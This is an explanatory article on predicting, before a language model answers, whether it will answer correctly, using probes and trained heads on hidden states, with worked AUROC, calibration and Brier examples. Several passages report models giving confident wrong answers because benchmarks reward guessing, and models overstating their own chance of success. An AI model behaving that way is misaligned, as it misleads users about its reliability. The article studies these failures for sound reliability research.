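# Predicting from the question alone whether a language model will answer correctly

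## What is being predicted, and what exists inside the model before it answers

A large language model is a program that reads a text and continues it piece by piece. People use these models to answer factual questions, but the wrong answers are written as fluently as the right ones. Correctness prediction estimates which answers are wrong. Most methods score an answer after the model has written something. Prediction from the question alone makes the estimate before the model writes anything, using the numbers it computed while reading the question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did influential early work on this idea in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, training models at the AI company Anthropic to predict which questions they could answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) still found relatively little work on estimates made before the answer.

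### Hallucination, and why an early warning is useful

Here, a hallucination is a wrong factual answer given as though it were true. This is close to the "confident, plausible falsehoods" described in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Other writers also use the word for a summary that contradicts its source document, which is a different failure.

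Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The researchers argue that this happens partly because most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model tuned to score well on them learns to guess. A model can in principle avoid guessing by declining to answer when it is uncertain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

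Leading models still guess a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from an independent benchmarking firm, measures how often. It has 3,000 open-answer questions, which the models face without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The firm takes all the questions a model did not get right and computes the share on which it gave a wrong answer, as opposed to a partial answer or none:

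hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

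The denominator of these percentages excludes every question the model got right, which makes them easy to misread. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the other 42%, and it gave wrong answers to slightly under 5% of the whole test. A model with high accuracy can still guess often when it doesn't know the answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score (correct minus incorrect) of 67. That implies wrong answers on about 12% of the questions, which is more than half of those it failed to get right.

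Readers also can't rely on an answer's wording to warn them that it may be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models with downloadable weights 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key piece missing, such as the name of the person it was about. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge like "I think" or "might". Removing the key piece raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%, yet the models hedged their wrong answers about as often as before (27.3% against 22.3%, a difference that could easily be chance). Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so hedges carry some information, but too little to act on.

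A warning before generation can spare the user both a wrong answer and the wait for it. If the interface shows text as the model produces it, a check on the finished answer comes after the user has read the mistake. Generation can also be slow. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured 81 seconds per medical exam question for a small model that reasons before it answers. If a forecast is ready when the model finishes reading the question, the system can abstain, look the fact up, or pass the question to a larger model or a person without first generating a wrong answer.

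Strictly speaking, these forecasts predict correctness, which covers more than hallucination. In some of the experiments, for example, the error is a program that fails its tests. Correctness is also a property of a single answer, and a model that picks its words with some randomness can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. Kadavath and colleagues therefore predict the model's success rate, the share of its sampled answers to a question that are correct. They call the prediction P(IK), for "probability that I know". If a model gets a question right in seven samples out of ten, the ideal forecast is 0.7. No score computed from the question alone can improve on that, because such a score is the same for all ten samples.

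### From the prompt to the hidden state

The text a model receives is its prompt. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. A standard layer has two steps. The attention step adds information from other tokens' vectors to each token's vector, in proportions the model computes as it runs. The feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately.

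A hidden state is the vector that a model holds for one token at one layer, so a prompt of 20 tokens in a model with 36 layers gives 720 hidden states. The length of a hidden state depends on the model. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a model whose hidden states each contain 2,560 numbers. For each of 444 programming tasks, the paper recorded one hidden state per layer and labelled each one by whether the code the model then wrote passed its tests.

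In the models behind most chatbots, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden state can't reflect anything that comes later. In the question "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?", the hidden state at "Adam" is the same whichever Adam the question is about, because the surname comes later. The hidden state at "Kalai" can reflect the full name, but not that the question is about a birthday. Researchers usually use the hidden state at the last prompt token, the final token the model reads before it generates, because it can draw on the whole prompt. In a chat model, this token is generally part of the formatting that follows the question and opens the model's turn.

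The model processes the whole prompt in one pass, called the prefill. An output step then uses the top layer's hidden state at the last prompt token to assign a probability to every possible next token. So when a question-only score becomes available, the model has not written any of its answer, but it has already computed the probabilities for the answer's first token.

The vector may not contain any information about whether the answer will be right. Training shaped it for predicting the next token, and its length is fixed no matter how long the question is. Finding out what it contains requires another tool, and there are two main kinds.

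A probe is a small classifier trained on the hidden states of a model whose weights stay fixed. It is usually a logistic regression, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where h is the hidden state and the weights w and offset b are fitted to questions with graded answers. Alkiek and colleagues note that running the probe requires one dot product.

A trained head is an output layer added to the model and trained, usually together with the model's weights, to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues trained a head this way and used its output at the last token of the question as P(IK).

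A probe that works on a frozen model shows that the model already contained the information, but if a head is trained together with the model's weights, the training may have added it.

### When a score becomes available

A question-only score is computed before the first answer token, while an after-answer score needs at least one generated answer. Between those two points, the model is still writing its answer.

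| Moment | What the score can draw on | Generation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | The question's text and the hidden states from reading it | None |
| During the answer | The above, plus the tokens written so far and their hidden states | Part of an answer |
| After one answer | The complete answer, the probability the model gave each of its tokens, and the hidden states at its end | One answer |
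| After several answers | All of that for each answer, plus how far the answers agree | Several answers |

Researchers who study uncertainty in language models make some of these distinctions in their own terms. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) separates single-pass methods, which can score a single generation, from consensus-based methods, which measure disagreement among several. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes single-generation methods for still needing the full text, and examines whether a short opening stretch of the answer, or the input alone, is enough to estimate uncertainty.

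The phrase "before the answer" can describe two of these rows, so readers should check which one a published predictor belongs to. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), subtitled "Reading Correctness Before the Answer", includes a test that uses hidden states from 48 tokens into the model's reasoning. A filter removed responses that had already stated an answer by then, but it missed one answer format, so 15 of the remaining 412 did state one. The subtitle is accurate for the other 397. However, a probe could use information about how the reasoning was going, so a result of this kind is not evidence about what was inside the model when it had only read the question.

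### Ranking and calibration

The standard measure of such scores is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose a model answers five questions. The three it gets right had scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two it gets wrong had 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one gives six pairs:

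- 0.9 is above both 0.6 and 0.2, so both pairs are in the right order.
- 0.7 is also above both, which makes four.
- 0.4 is above 0.2 but below 0.6, so one pair is right and one wrong.

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie would count as half a correctly ordered pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The hedges that Sadi and colleagues coded reached 0.56, and the probe at 48 tokens in *Operational Proto-Introspection* reached 0.758.

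AUROC is more informative than accuracy when the numbers of successes and failures are unequal, as they usually are. In that 48-token test, 45 of the 412 responses were wrong. A predictor that forecast success every time would have been right about 89% of the responses without catching any errors, and its AUROC would have been 0.5.

But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five scores in the worked case by ten gives 0.09, 0.07 and 0.04 for the right answers and 0.06 and 0.02 for the wrong ones. Every pair keeps its order, so the AUROC is still 0.83. As probabilities, though, the new scores are far too low, because they average under 6% and the model was right 60% of the time.

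The shrunken scores lack calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among questions that receive a forecast of 0.7, a calibrated predictor should see about 70% answered correctly. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of questions answered correctly, and averages the gaps. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each, while others space the bins evenly from 0 to 1, so ECE figures from different papers may not be comparable. Five answers are too few for ten bins, so this example uses one. The original scores average 0.56 against a success rate of 0.60, a gap of 0.04, while the shrunken scores have a gap of 0.54.

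Good calibration is not useful by itself either. A predictor that gave every question the model's overall success rate would have an ECE of zero, but it could not tell which questions the model is more likely to answer correctly.

The Brier score takes in both properties. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. For the five original scores it is

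(0.1² + 0.3² + 0.6² + 0.6² + 0.2²) / 5 = 0.17

and for the same scores divided by ten it is 0.52. A constant forecast of 0.5 gets 0.25, which Kadavath and colleagues give as the chance level. That is a soft target when most answers are right. In the 48-token test, a constant forecast equal to the overall success rate of 89% would already score about 0.10, and a predictor has to beat that figure to have shown anything. Randomness in the answers also sets a floor. On a question with a success rate of 0.7, the ideal forecast of 0.7 still has an expected Brier score of 0.21.

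A predictor can rank questions well without being well calibrated. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia and applied it to arithmetic, code and story completion, it still had substantial power to separate the questions the models could answer from those they could not, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Alkiek and colleagues correct their probe's probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing function from scores to observed frequencies and so never reverses the order of two questions. The fit requires graded answers to the same kind of question the predictor will be used on.

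## Building a probe on the question's hidden state

A probe learns from examples, so most of the work in building one is finding out which questions the model answers correctly. There are six steps:

1. Choose questions, some of which the model gets right and some wrong.
2. Run the model over each prompt and store the hidden state at the last prompt token, usually for several layers.
3. Let the model answer the same prompt.
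4. Grade the answers.
5. Fit a classifier that predicts the grade from the stored hidden state.
6. Test the classifier on questions that played no part in fitting it.

Nearly all the computing goes into steps 2 and 3. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used about 160 GPU hours, most of it to collect hidden states from six models. Fitting their probe took less than three minutes on a CPU. The hardest decisions are in step 4, because the probe learns from all the labels, including those the grader got wrong.

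### Collecting questions, hidden states and answers

The classifier needs many examples of both correct and incorrect answers. If a model answers 97% of a dataset correctly, 1,000 questions yield only about 30 failures. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore looked for datasets on which their models had middling accuracy. They also avoided multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and its hidden state can't show which guesses will be right. However, a probe fitted to questions selected by difficulty will give probabilities that are too low for users whose questions are easier on average and too high for users whose questions are harder.

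The hidden states take up little space. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, stored 29 vectors per question for the 28-layer model Qwen3-1.7B, one for the input and one for each layer, each with 2,048 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is about 120 kilobytes per question, or 1.2 gigabytes for 10,000 questions. The software had already applied the model's final rescaling step to Kazei's top vector, so it isn't exactly the last layer's output. Either version can work, but the probe has to use the same one in deployment as in fitting.

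The prompt in step 3 must match the prompt in step 2 exactly, including any system message, worked examples and chat formatting, because these all change the hidden state and can change the answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues put three worked examples before each question to keep the answers in a format they could grade. Length limits also affect the labels. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* capped each program at 1,024 tokens, and a program that hits such a cap will usually fail its tests even if the model would have completed it correctly.

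### One answer or a success rate

The simplest way to label a question is to check one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This is also called temperature 0, where temperature is the setting that controls randomness. At temperature 1, the model samples each token in proportion to its probability. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues and Kazei both labelled greedy answers, which is the right choice for a system that will answer greedily. But *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) notes that models usually answer with some randomness. In that case, the quantity to predict is the success rate.

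A greedy label can be far from the success rate. Suppose a model gives the correct birth year with probability 0.3 and spreads the other 0.7 thinly over twenty wrong years. Its greedy answer is correct, so the label is 1, although about seven in ten samples would be wrong. The label can also be 0 when most samples would be right, because the right answer's probability is split among several wordings and a wrong answer is the most probable single output. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, describe both cases and argue that a probe trained on greedy labels may learn quirks of the decoding method.

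They instead sample ten answers per question at temperature 1 and train on the share that are wrong, which is one minus the success rate. Logistic regression can handle such fractional labels. For a question with success rate y and forecast p, the loss is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

which equals the average loss over the ten answers if each has its own label of 0 or 1. Some software accepts only whole labels. In that case the builder can enter each question twice, as a success with weight y and as a failure with weight 1 − y, and get the same fit.

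Miftakhova and Zaytsev compared the two kinds of label on five models and three question sets. Using the ten-sample rate as the label instead of one greedy answer raised the AUROC of their best probe by 0.027 on average. The largest gain was from 0.544 to 0.625, for Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. For two other models on HotpotQA, the reported figures are identical for both labels.

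Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 0.7, the measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14. A single answer sampled at temperature 1 gives a noisier estimate, but an unbiased one, unlike a greedy answer. In Miftakhova and Zaytsev's error bound, the part due to sampling noise shrinks as the total number of graded answers grows. By that measure, one sampled answer to each of 10,000 questions is as good for training as ten answers to each of 1,000, and it covers more questions. Repeated sampling is more useful when questions are scarce. It also helps in the test set, where it shows how much of the remaining error comes from randomness in the sampled answers.

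A success rate holds only for the settings used to generate the answers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that the difficulty its probes detected varied with the decoding settings. Miftakhova and Zaytsev leave open how well a probe trained on answers at temperature 1 predicts answers at another temperature.

### How grading errors get into the labels

Unit tests can grade programs. For factual questions, the usual grader compares the answer with a reference, and the simplest version checks whether the answer contains the reference string. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) grade trivia answers this way in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*. This method marks a correct answer wrong if its wording doesn't match a reference. For example, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' data includes a question about which country the town of Hungerford is in. If the only reference is "United Kingdom", the grader will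 reject "UK" and "England", so it needs a list of accepted aliases. The method would also accept a wrong answer that contains the reference string, such as "Ireland, not the United Kingdom".

The answer key may also be wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues list a few of their model's most confident mistakes and give 1962 as the correct birth year of the painter Kazimir Malevich, who was born in 1879. This could be a misprint in the paper or a wrong label in the dataset.

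Many researchers have used ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, and counted answers that score below a threshold such as 0.3 as wrong. This penalizes answers written as full sentences. If the reference is "cartilage" and the model replies "The term for this tissue is cartilage", only one of the answer's seven words matches. Precision is 1/7 and recall is 1, so the score is 0.25 and the correct answer is counted as wrong.

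The choice of grader can change a study's conclusions. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested several after-answer scores against labels from ROUGE-L and labels from a language model judge. One score, based on how improbable the answer's words were under the model, had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels for a Mistral model answering real search queries. For a Llama model on trivia, the same score's AUROC was higher with the judge's labels, at 0.789 compared with 0.733. When people graded 200 of the answers, the judge's agreement with them was 0.723 and ROUGE-L's was 0.142, though the researchers had deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed. Answer length alone also predicted the labels about as well as some elaborate methods did. If a grader fails long answers, a question-only probe could therefore score well just by learning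 which questions lead to long answers.

Language-model judges handle differences in wording better, but they may apply the wrong standard. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) labelled 900 answers by hand and compared automatic graders with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 between two people on the answers they both labelled, but 0.35 to 0.47 between ROUGE-L and the human labels, even with thresholds tuned on human labels.

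GPT-5.4, with a prompt that asked it to check answers for faithfulness to the reference, reached a kappa of only 0.02 on one model's answers. It rejected 144 of the 147 answers that the human annotator had accepted, and accepted none that the annotator had rejected. Many such wrong rejections happen because an answer adds correct details that a short reference doesn't contain. A second prompt told the judge to mark an answer wrong if it contradicts the reference or states something false, but not merely because it says more. This raised kappa to 0.62. The same change made a small judge, Llama-3-8B, too lenient, and it accepted 117 of the 153 wrong answers from the graded model. Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking any automatic grader against a small set of human labels before relying on it.

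Replies such as "I don't know" also need a label. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues count them as wrong, which suits a predictor of correctness. *CHORD* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, groups them with correct answers to avoid treating admitted uncertainty as a confident error. That grouping suits a predictor of misleading answers.

If refusals count as wrong, a probe may get much of its score from predicting them. Kazei sorted answers into correct, wrong and refused. Of Qwen3-1.7B's 784 answers, 235 were correct, 402 were wrong and 147 were refusals, and a probe separated the refusals from the wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944. Llama 3.2 3B failed 487 questions about events after its training data ended, and 475 of those failures were refusals, so for those questions "wrong" and "refused" are almost the same label. Keeping three labels lets the builder calculate the AUROC with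 and without refusals. When Kazei excluded the refusals for Llama on two trivia sets, about 83% of the probe's advantage over text-only baselines remained.

Some researchers discard answers they can't grade clearly, which gives cleaner labels but an easier test. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined three automatic measures: a model that classifies whether one text follows from another, ROUGE-L, and QuestEval, which compares texts using questions and answers. They labelled a response good if the model classified it as following and its ROUGE-L and QuestEval scores were above their medians. They labelled it bad if all three results were the opposite, and left out mixed cases.

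The mixed cases probably include many half-right and ambiguous answers, which are hard to predict. A deployed system can't leave them out, because identifying them requires a finished answer and a reference. The median rule is also a problem because it puts about half of the responses below the cutoff, however good the model is.

Random grading errors make a probe look worse than it is. Suppose the test set has equal numbers of successes and failures, and the grader flips each label with probability e. If the probe's true AUROC is A, the measured value will be about

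e + (1 − 2e)A

If one label in ten is flipped at random, a true AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.78. Systematic label errors can instead raise the measured AUROC if the predictor shares them. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that test labels from a language model made detectors based on language models look better than they were, while random flips made detectors look worse.

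### The difference-of-means probe

The probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use needs only two averages. One is the mean hidden state for questions the model answered correctly, and the other is the mean for questions it got wrong. The vector w is the first mean minus the second, and μ is the midpoint between them. The score for a new hidden state h is

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / |w|

where the dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and |w| is the length of w. The score measures how far h lies from the midpoint in the direction of the "correct" mean.

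Take hidden states with only two numbers. If the mean for correct questions is (3, 1) and the mean for wrong ones is (1, 0), then

- w = (3, 1) − (1, 0) = (2, 1)
- μ = (2, 0.5)
- |w| = √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24

For a new state h = (3, 0), h − μ is (1, −0.5). Its dot product with w is 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and dividing by 2.24 gives a score of about 0.67. The correct mean scores 1.12 and the wrong mean −1.12, so the new state is on the "correct" side, a little over halfway from the midpoint to the correct mean.

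The score is not a probability, and a state far from both means can score well above 1.12. To convert scores to probabilities, the builder has to fit another function, such as the isotonic regression that Alkiek and colleagues used, on graded questions. The AUROC doesn't require this step because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose this probe to test whether a single direction in the hidden state separates questions the model answers correctly from those it answers incorrectly. They accepted that a more flexible classifier might be more accurate. The layer is the only setting to tune.

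### Logistic regression and multilayer probes

The difference of means ignores how widely the hidden states vary around each mean. Suppose that in the example above, the two numbers vary independently within each group, the first with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 0.25. The groups then overlap heavily on the first number, so it is a poor guide. If both groups are bell-shaped and equally large, logistic regression with enough data will in effect divide each entry of w by its variance, which gives the direction (0.5, 4). The state (3, 0) now gets 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5, which puts it on the "wrong" side. The two probes disagree about this question, and their directions are 56° apart.

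Kazei found a similar gap in a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, where the difference of means and the logistic-regression direction for separating refusals from wrong answers were 63° apart. Kazei attributes the gap to the difference of means also reflecting what the questions were about and how recent their subjects were.

The extra flexibility of logistic regression brings a risk of overfitting. *Code Correctness* had 2,560 numbers per hidden state and about 355 training tasks in each split. With more numbers than examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. The paper therefore uses three steps:

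1. Rescale each of the 2,560 numbers to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and keep enough of them to cover 95% of the variance.
3. Fit logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

Kazei goes further and keeps only 16 directions.

A multilayer probe is a small neural network and can find patterns that no single direction captures. Ji and colleagues used one modelled on the feed-forward step inside Llama models. It has 4,096 inputs, 11,008 hidden units and about 90 million weights. Logistic regression on the same vector would need 4,097 weights. On four kinds of task, their probe was 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points more accurate than a standard multilayer network. They don't report results for a linear probe, so it's unclear how much of the accuracy came from using a network instead.

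### Testing on held-out questions

The probe must be tested on questions that are not in the training set. If a builder samples ten answers to a question and splits them between the training and test sets, the same hidden state appears in both, and the probe can memorize it. All answers to a question must therefore go in the same set, and paraphrases of the question should go there too. The rescaling, the layer, the strength of the penalty and any other choice based on the data must also be set using only the training questions.

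*Code Correctness* chooses the probe's layer and penalty by nested cross-validation. It randomly splits the tasks into 80% for training and 20% for testing, then uses five smaller splits within the training set to choose the layer and penalty. It refits the probe on the whole training set and scores it once on the test set. It repeats the whole process for 50 random splits. The probe's average AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a predictor that used only the length of the prompt.

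The paper gives a 95% interval of ±0.008, but all 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks. The interval therefore reflects variation between splits and understates the uncertainty about new tasks. A standard approximation based on the number of tasks gives about ±0.035.

### Early results across many tasks

Ji and colleagues ran one of the first broad tests, using Llama 2 7B, a model released in 2023. They tested it on more than 700 datasets from a public collection, covering 15 types of task, including question answering, translation, summarization and dialogue. Their multilayer probe used the query's last token to predict the good or bad label, with an average accuracy of 84.32%. Accuracy was 96.00% for converting numbers between formats, but 76.90% for translation and 74.22% for dialogue.

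These figures show that the method could work on many kinds of text, but they are hard to compare with later results because the filtering removed mixed cases and no person checked the labels. The share of examples labeled bad also differed greatly between tasks, so the same accuracy can mean more on one task than on another. Title generation had the highest rate of apparent hallucination, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the lack of a single standard answer. If they are right, the high rate is partly due to the grading.

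The probe did not transfer well between tasks. When trained on question answering, its predictions were correct for 73.32% of items from unseen question-answering datasets and 65.10% of translations. When trained on translation, its predictions were correct for only 37.50% of question-answering items, worse than flipping a coin.

### Results for trivia and other factual questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They computed each model's direction from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, after using 10,000 separate questions to choose the layer. They then applied the same direction, without refitting, to five other datasets:

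- the countries that cities are in
- the birth years of notable people
- the countries that won particular Olympic gold medals
- simple arithmetic, such as 531 times 955
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words

The table gives the AUROC for each. The figures average five test folds, and their standard deviation was never above 0.035.

| Model | TriviaQA | Cities | Birth years | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
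|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

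On TriviaQA itself, AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.83. A model's score was often higher on cities or arithmetic, which were not in the probe's training data, but AUROC depends on the mix of questions, so a higher score doesn't mean the probe works better there. Questions are easier to rank in a dataset that combines world capitals with obscure towns than in one where every question is moderately hard. On medals, only the 70-billion-parameter model scored above 0.7, and on GSM8K the scores for all six models were close to chance. The GSM8K prompt showed final answers without any working, and the models got between 10.7% and 44.3% of the problems right. Directions computed from GSM8K itself did better there, so the low scores are at least partly due to poor transfer from TriviaQA.

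A probe can still rank questions well on a new dataset even when its cut-off between predicted success and failure no longer works. For Ministral 8B on cities, the AUROC was 0.840, but accuracy was only 0.500 with the cut-off from TriviaQA. Learning both the direction and the cut-off from cities gave an accuracy of 0.774.

The method needs few examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a probe trained on 160 graded questions performed usefully, and that one trained on about 2,560 did as well as one trained on the full set of 48,540. Grading a few hundred questions is therefore enough to find out whether the method works at all on a new dataset.

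Some of the models replied "I don't know" although the prompt had asked for an answer. The questions that got this reply scored lowest, below those the models tried and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues infer that the direction also measures something like confidence. Part of the pattern may come from the method, because the "I don't know" replies were counted as wrong answers and pulled that group's mean towards them. But that wouldn't place them below the other wrong answers unless their hidden states already differed along this direction.

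The score may partly measure how famous a person is, which also predicts whether a model knows their birth year. Among people whose birth years Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, and the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith had the lowest.

### Tests on newer open models

Later studies have repeated the basic result on newer models, though with different probes and graders. Miftakhova and Zaytsev tested five models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E2B, on questions from SQuAD (based on Wikipedia passages), Natural Questions (from Google searches) and HotpotQA. Their best probe reads all the prompt's tokens, learns how much weight to give each, and is trained on the model's success rate over ten sampled answers.

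| Model | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.857 | 0.815 | 0.748 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.780 | 0.716 | 0.633 |

A linear probe on the average of the prompt's top-layer hidden states did much worse, at 0.703, 0.639 and 0.588 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the weighted probe's lead may come from a better choice of layer. The study used an automatic grader based on string matching, ROUGE-L and a similarity model, and the researchers acknowledge that it sometimes makes mistakes.

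Mrykhin and Malykh tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters on TriviaQA, GSM8K and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. They added a few vectors to the prompt, as if they were extra tokens, and trained them together with a linear probe while keeping the model's own weights fixed. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, this method predicted correctness better before the model answered than an ordinary linear probe did from the finished answer. But the added vectors change what the model computes, so the result doesn't show that the information used for the forecast is present when the model reads the question normally. If the vectors come at the start of the prompt, which usually worked best, the model also has to read the question twice, once for the forecast and once to answer. Training took about 85 minutes on a graphics processor for the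 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA.

In a separate test on Gemma 3 12B, Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of the three datasets and tested on the third. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.57 for the linear probe and between 0.52 and 0.63 for their own probe. Transfer was much weaker here than from TriviaQA to cities or birth years, but TriviaQA and those two datasets all ask for short facts, while the three that Mrykhin and Malykh used differ in both subject and answer format.

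Kazei's results suggest that the strength of the signal depends on the model family. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B was 24.9 percentage points more accurate than the best text-only baseline. The difference was only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B, which is larger than the Llama model, so size doesn't explain Llama's advantage. Kazei points to a stage in Llama 3's training that taught the models to refuse questions they tended to get wrong, but didn't test whether that stage is the cause.

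## Training a head to predict "I know this"

Kazei suspects that one stage of Llama 3's training made the model's hidden states more informative about its upcoming answers. Developers can aim for the same effect by training a head together with the model's weights. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022, and most later designs take the same basic approach.

### How Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK)

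They worked with four models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, none of which had any training as a chat assistant. The basic version used only TriviaQA:

1. Put ten solved trivia questions in front of each new question, so that the model answers in a format a string comparison can grade.
2. Sample 30 answers at temperature 1 and grade each one.
3. Turn every answer into a training example that pairs the question with the label "I know" or "I don't know".
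4. Compute the cross-entropy loss from the head's output at the last token of the question only.
5. Use that loss to update the head and every weight in the model.

A question that the model gets right 20 times out of 30 appears 30 times in the training data, with 20 "I know" labels and 10 "I don't know" labels. This has the same effect as a fractional label of 20/30, so training moves the forecast towards the success rate.

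The hard labels also make training noisy, because copies of the same question have contradictory labels. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger-than-normal batches were important, and used batches of 7,680 examples, enough to hold all the copies of 256 questions.

### Why they chose a head over a stated percentage

They also tried training the model to answer the question "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a percentage from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10. They hoped this version would adapt to new kinds of question from a few examples in the prompt. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they kept the head, which can also give a score at any token. They still thought that training the model to state its confidence in words deserved another try.

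Without special training, models are poor at stating how likely they are to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for their probability of success before each of 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than random at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, found an average correlation of only 0.04 between stated confidence and accuracy across ten open models. Trained heads on the same models reached a correlation of 0.73.

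A model can also learn to state its confidence. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) trained models to give their confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, then averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. This needs no separate head because it uses the model's existing output step. But the models scored answers they had already written, so the results may not hold for scores based on the question alone.

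### Results on familiar and new tasks

Kadavath and colleagues compared two versions of the 52-billion-parameter predictor. They trained one on TriviaQA alone and the other on TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA (supplying the missing last word of a story passage) and writing Python functions that pass tests. They trained neither on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. For these figures, a question counts as a success if more than half of the model's samples were correct.

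| Task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

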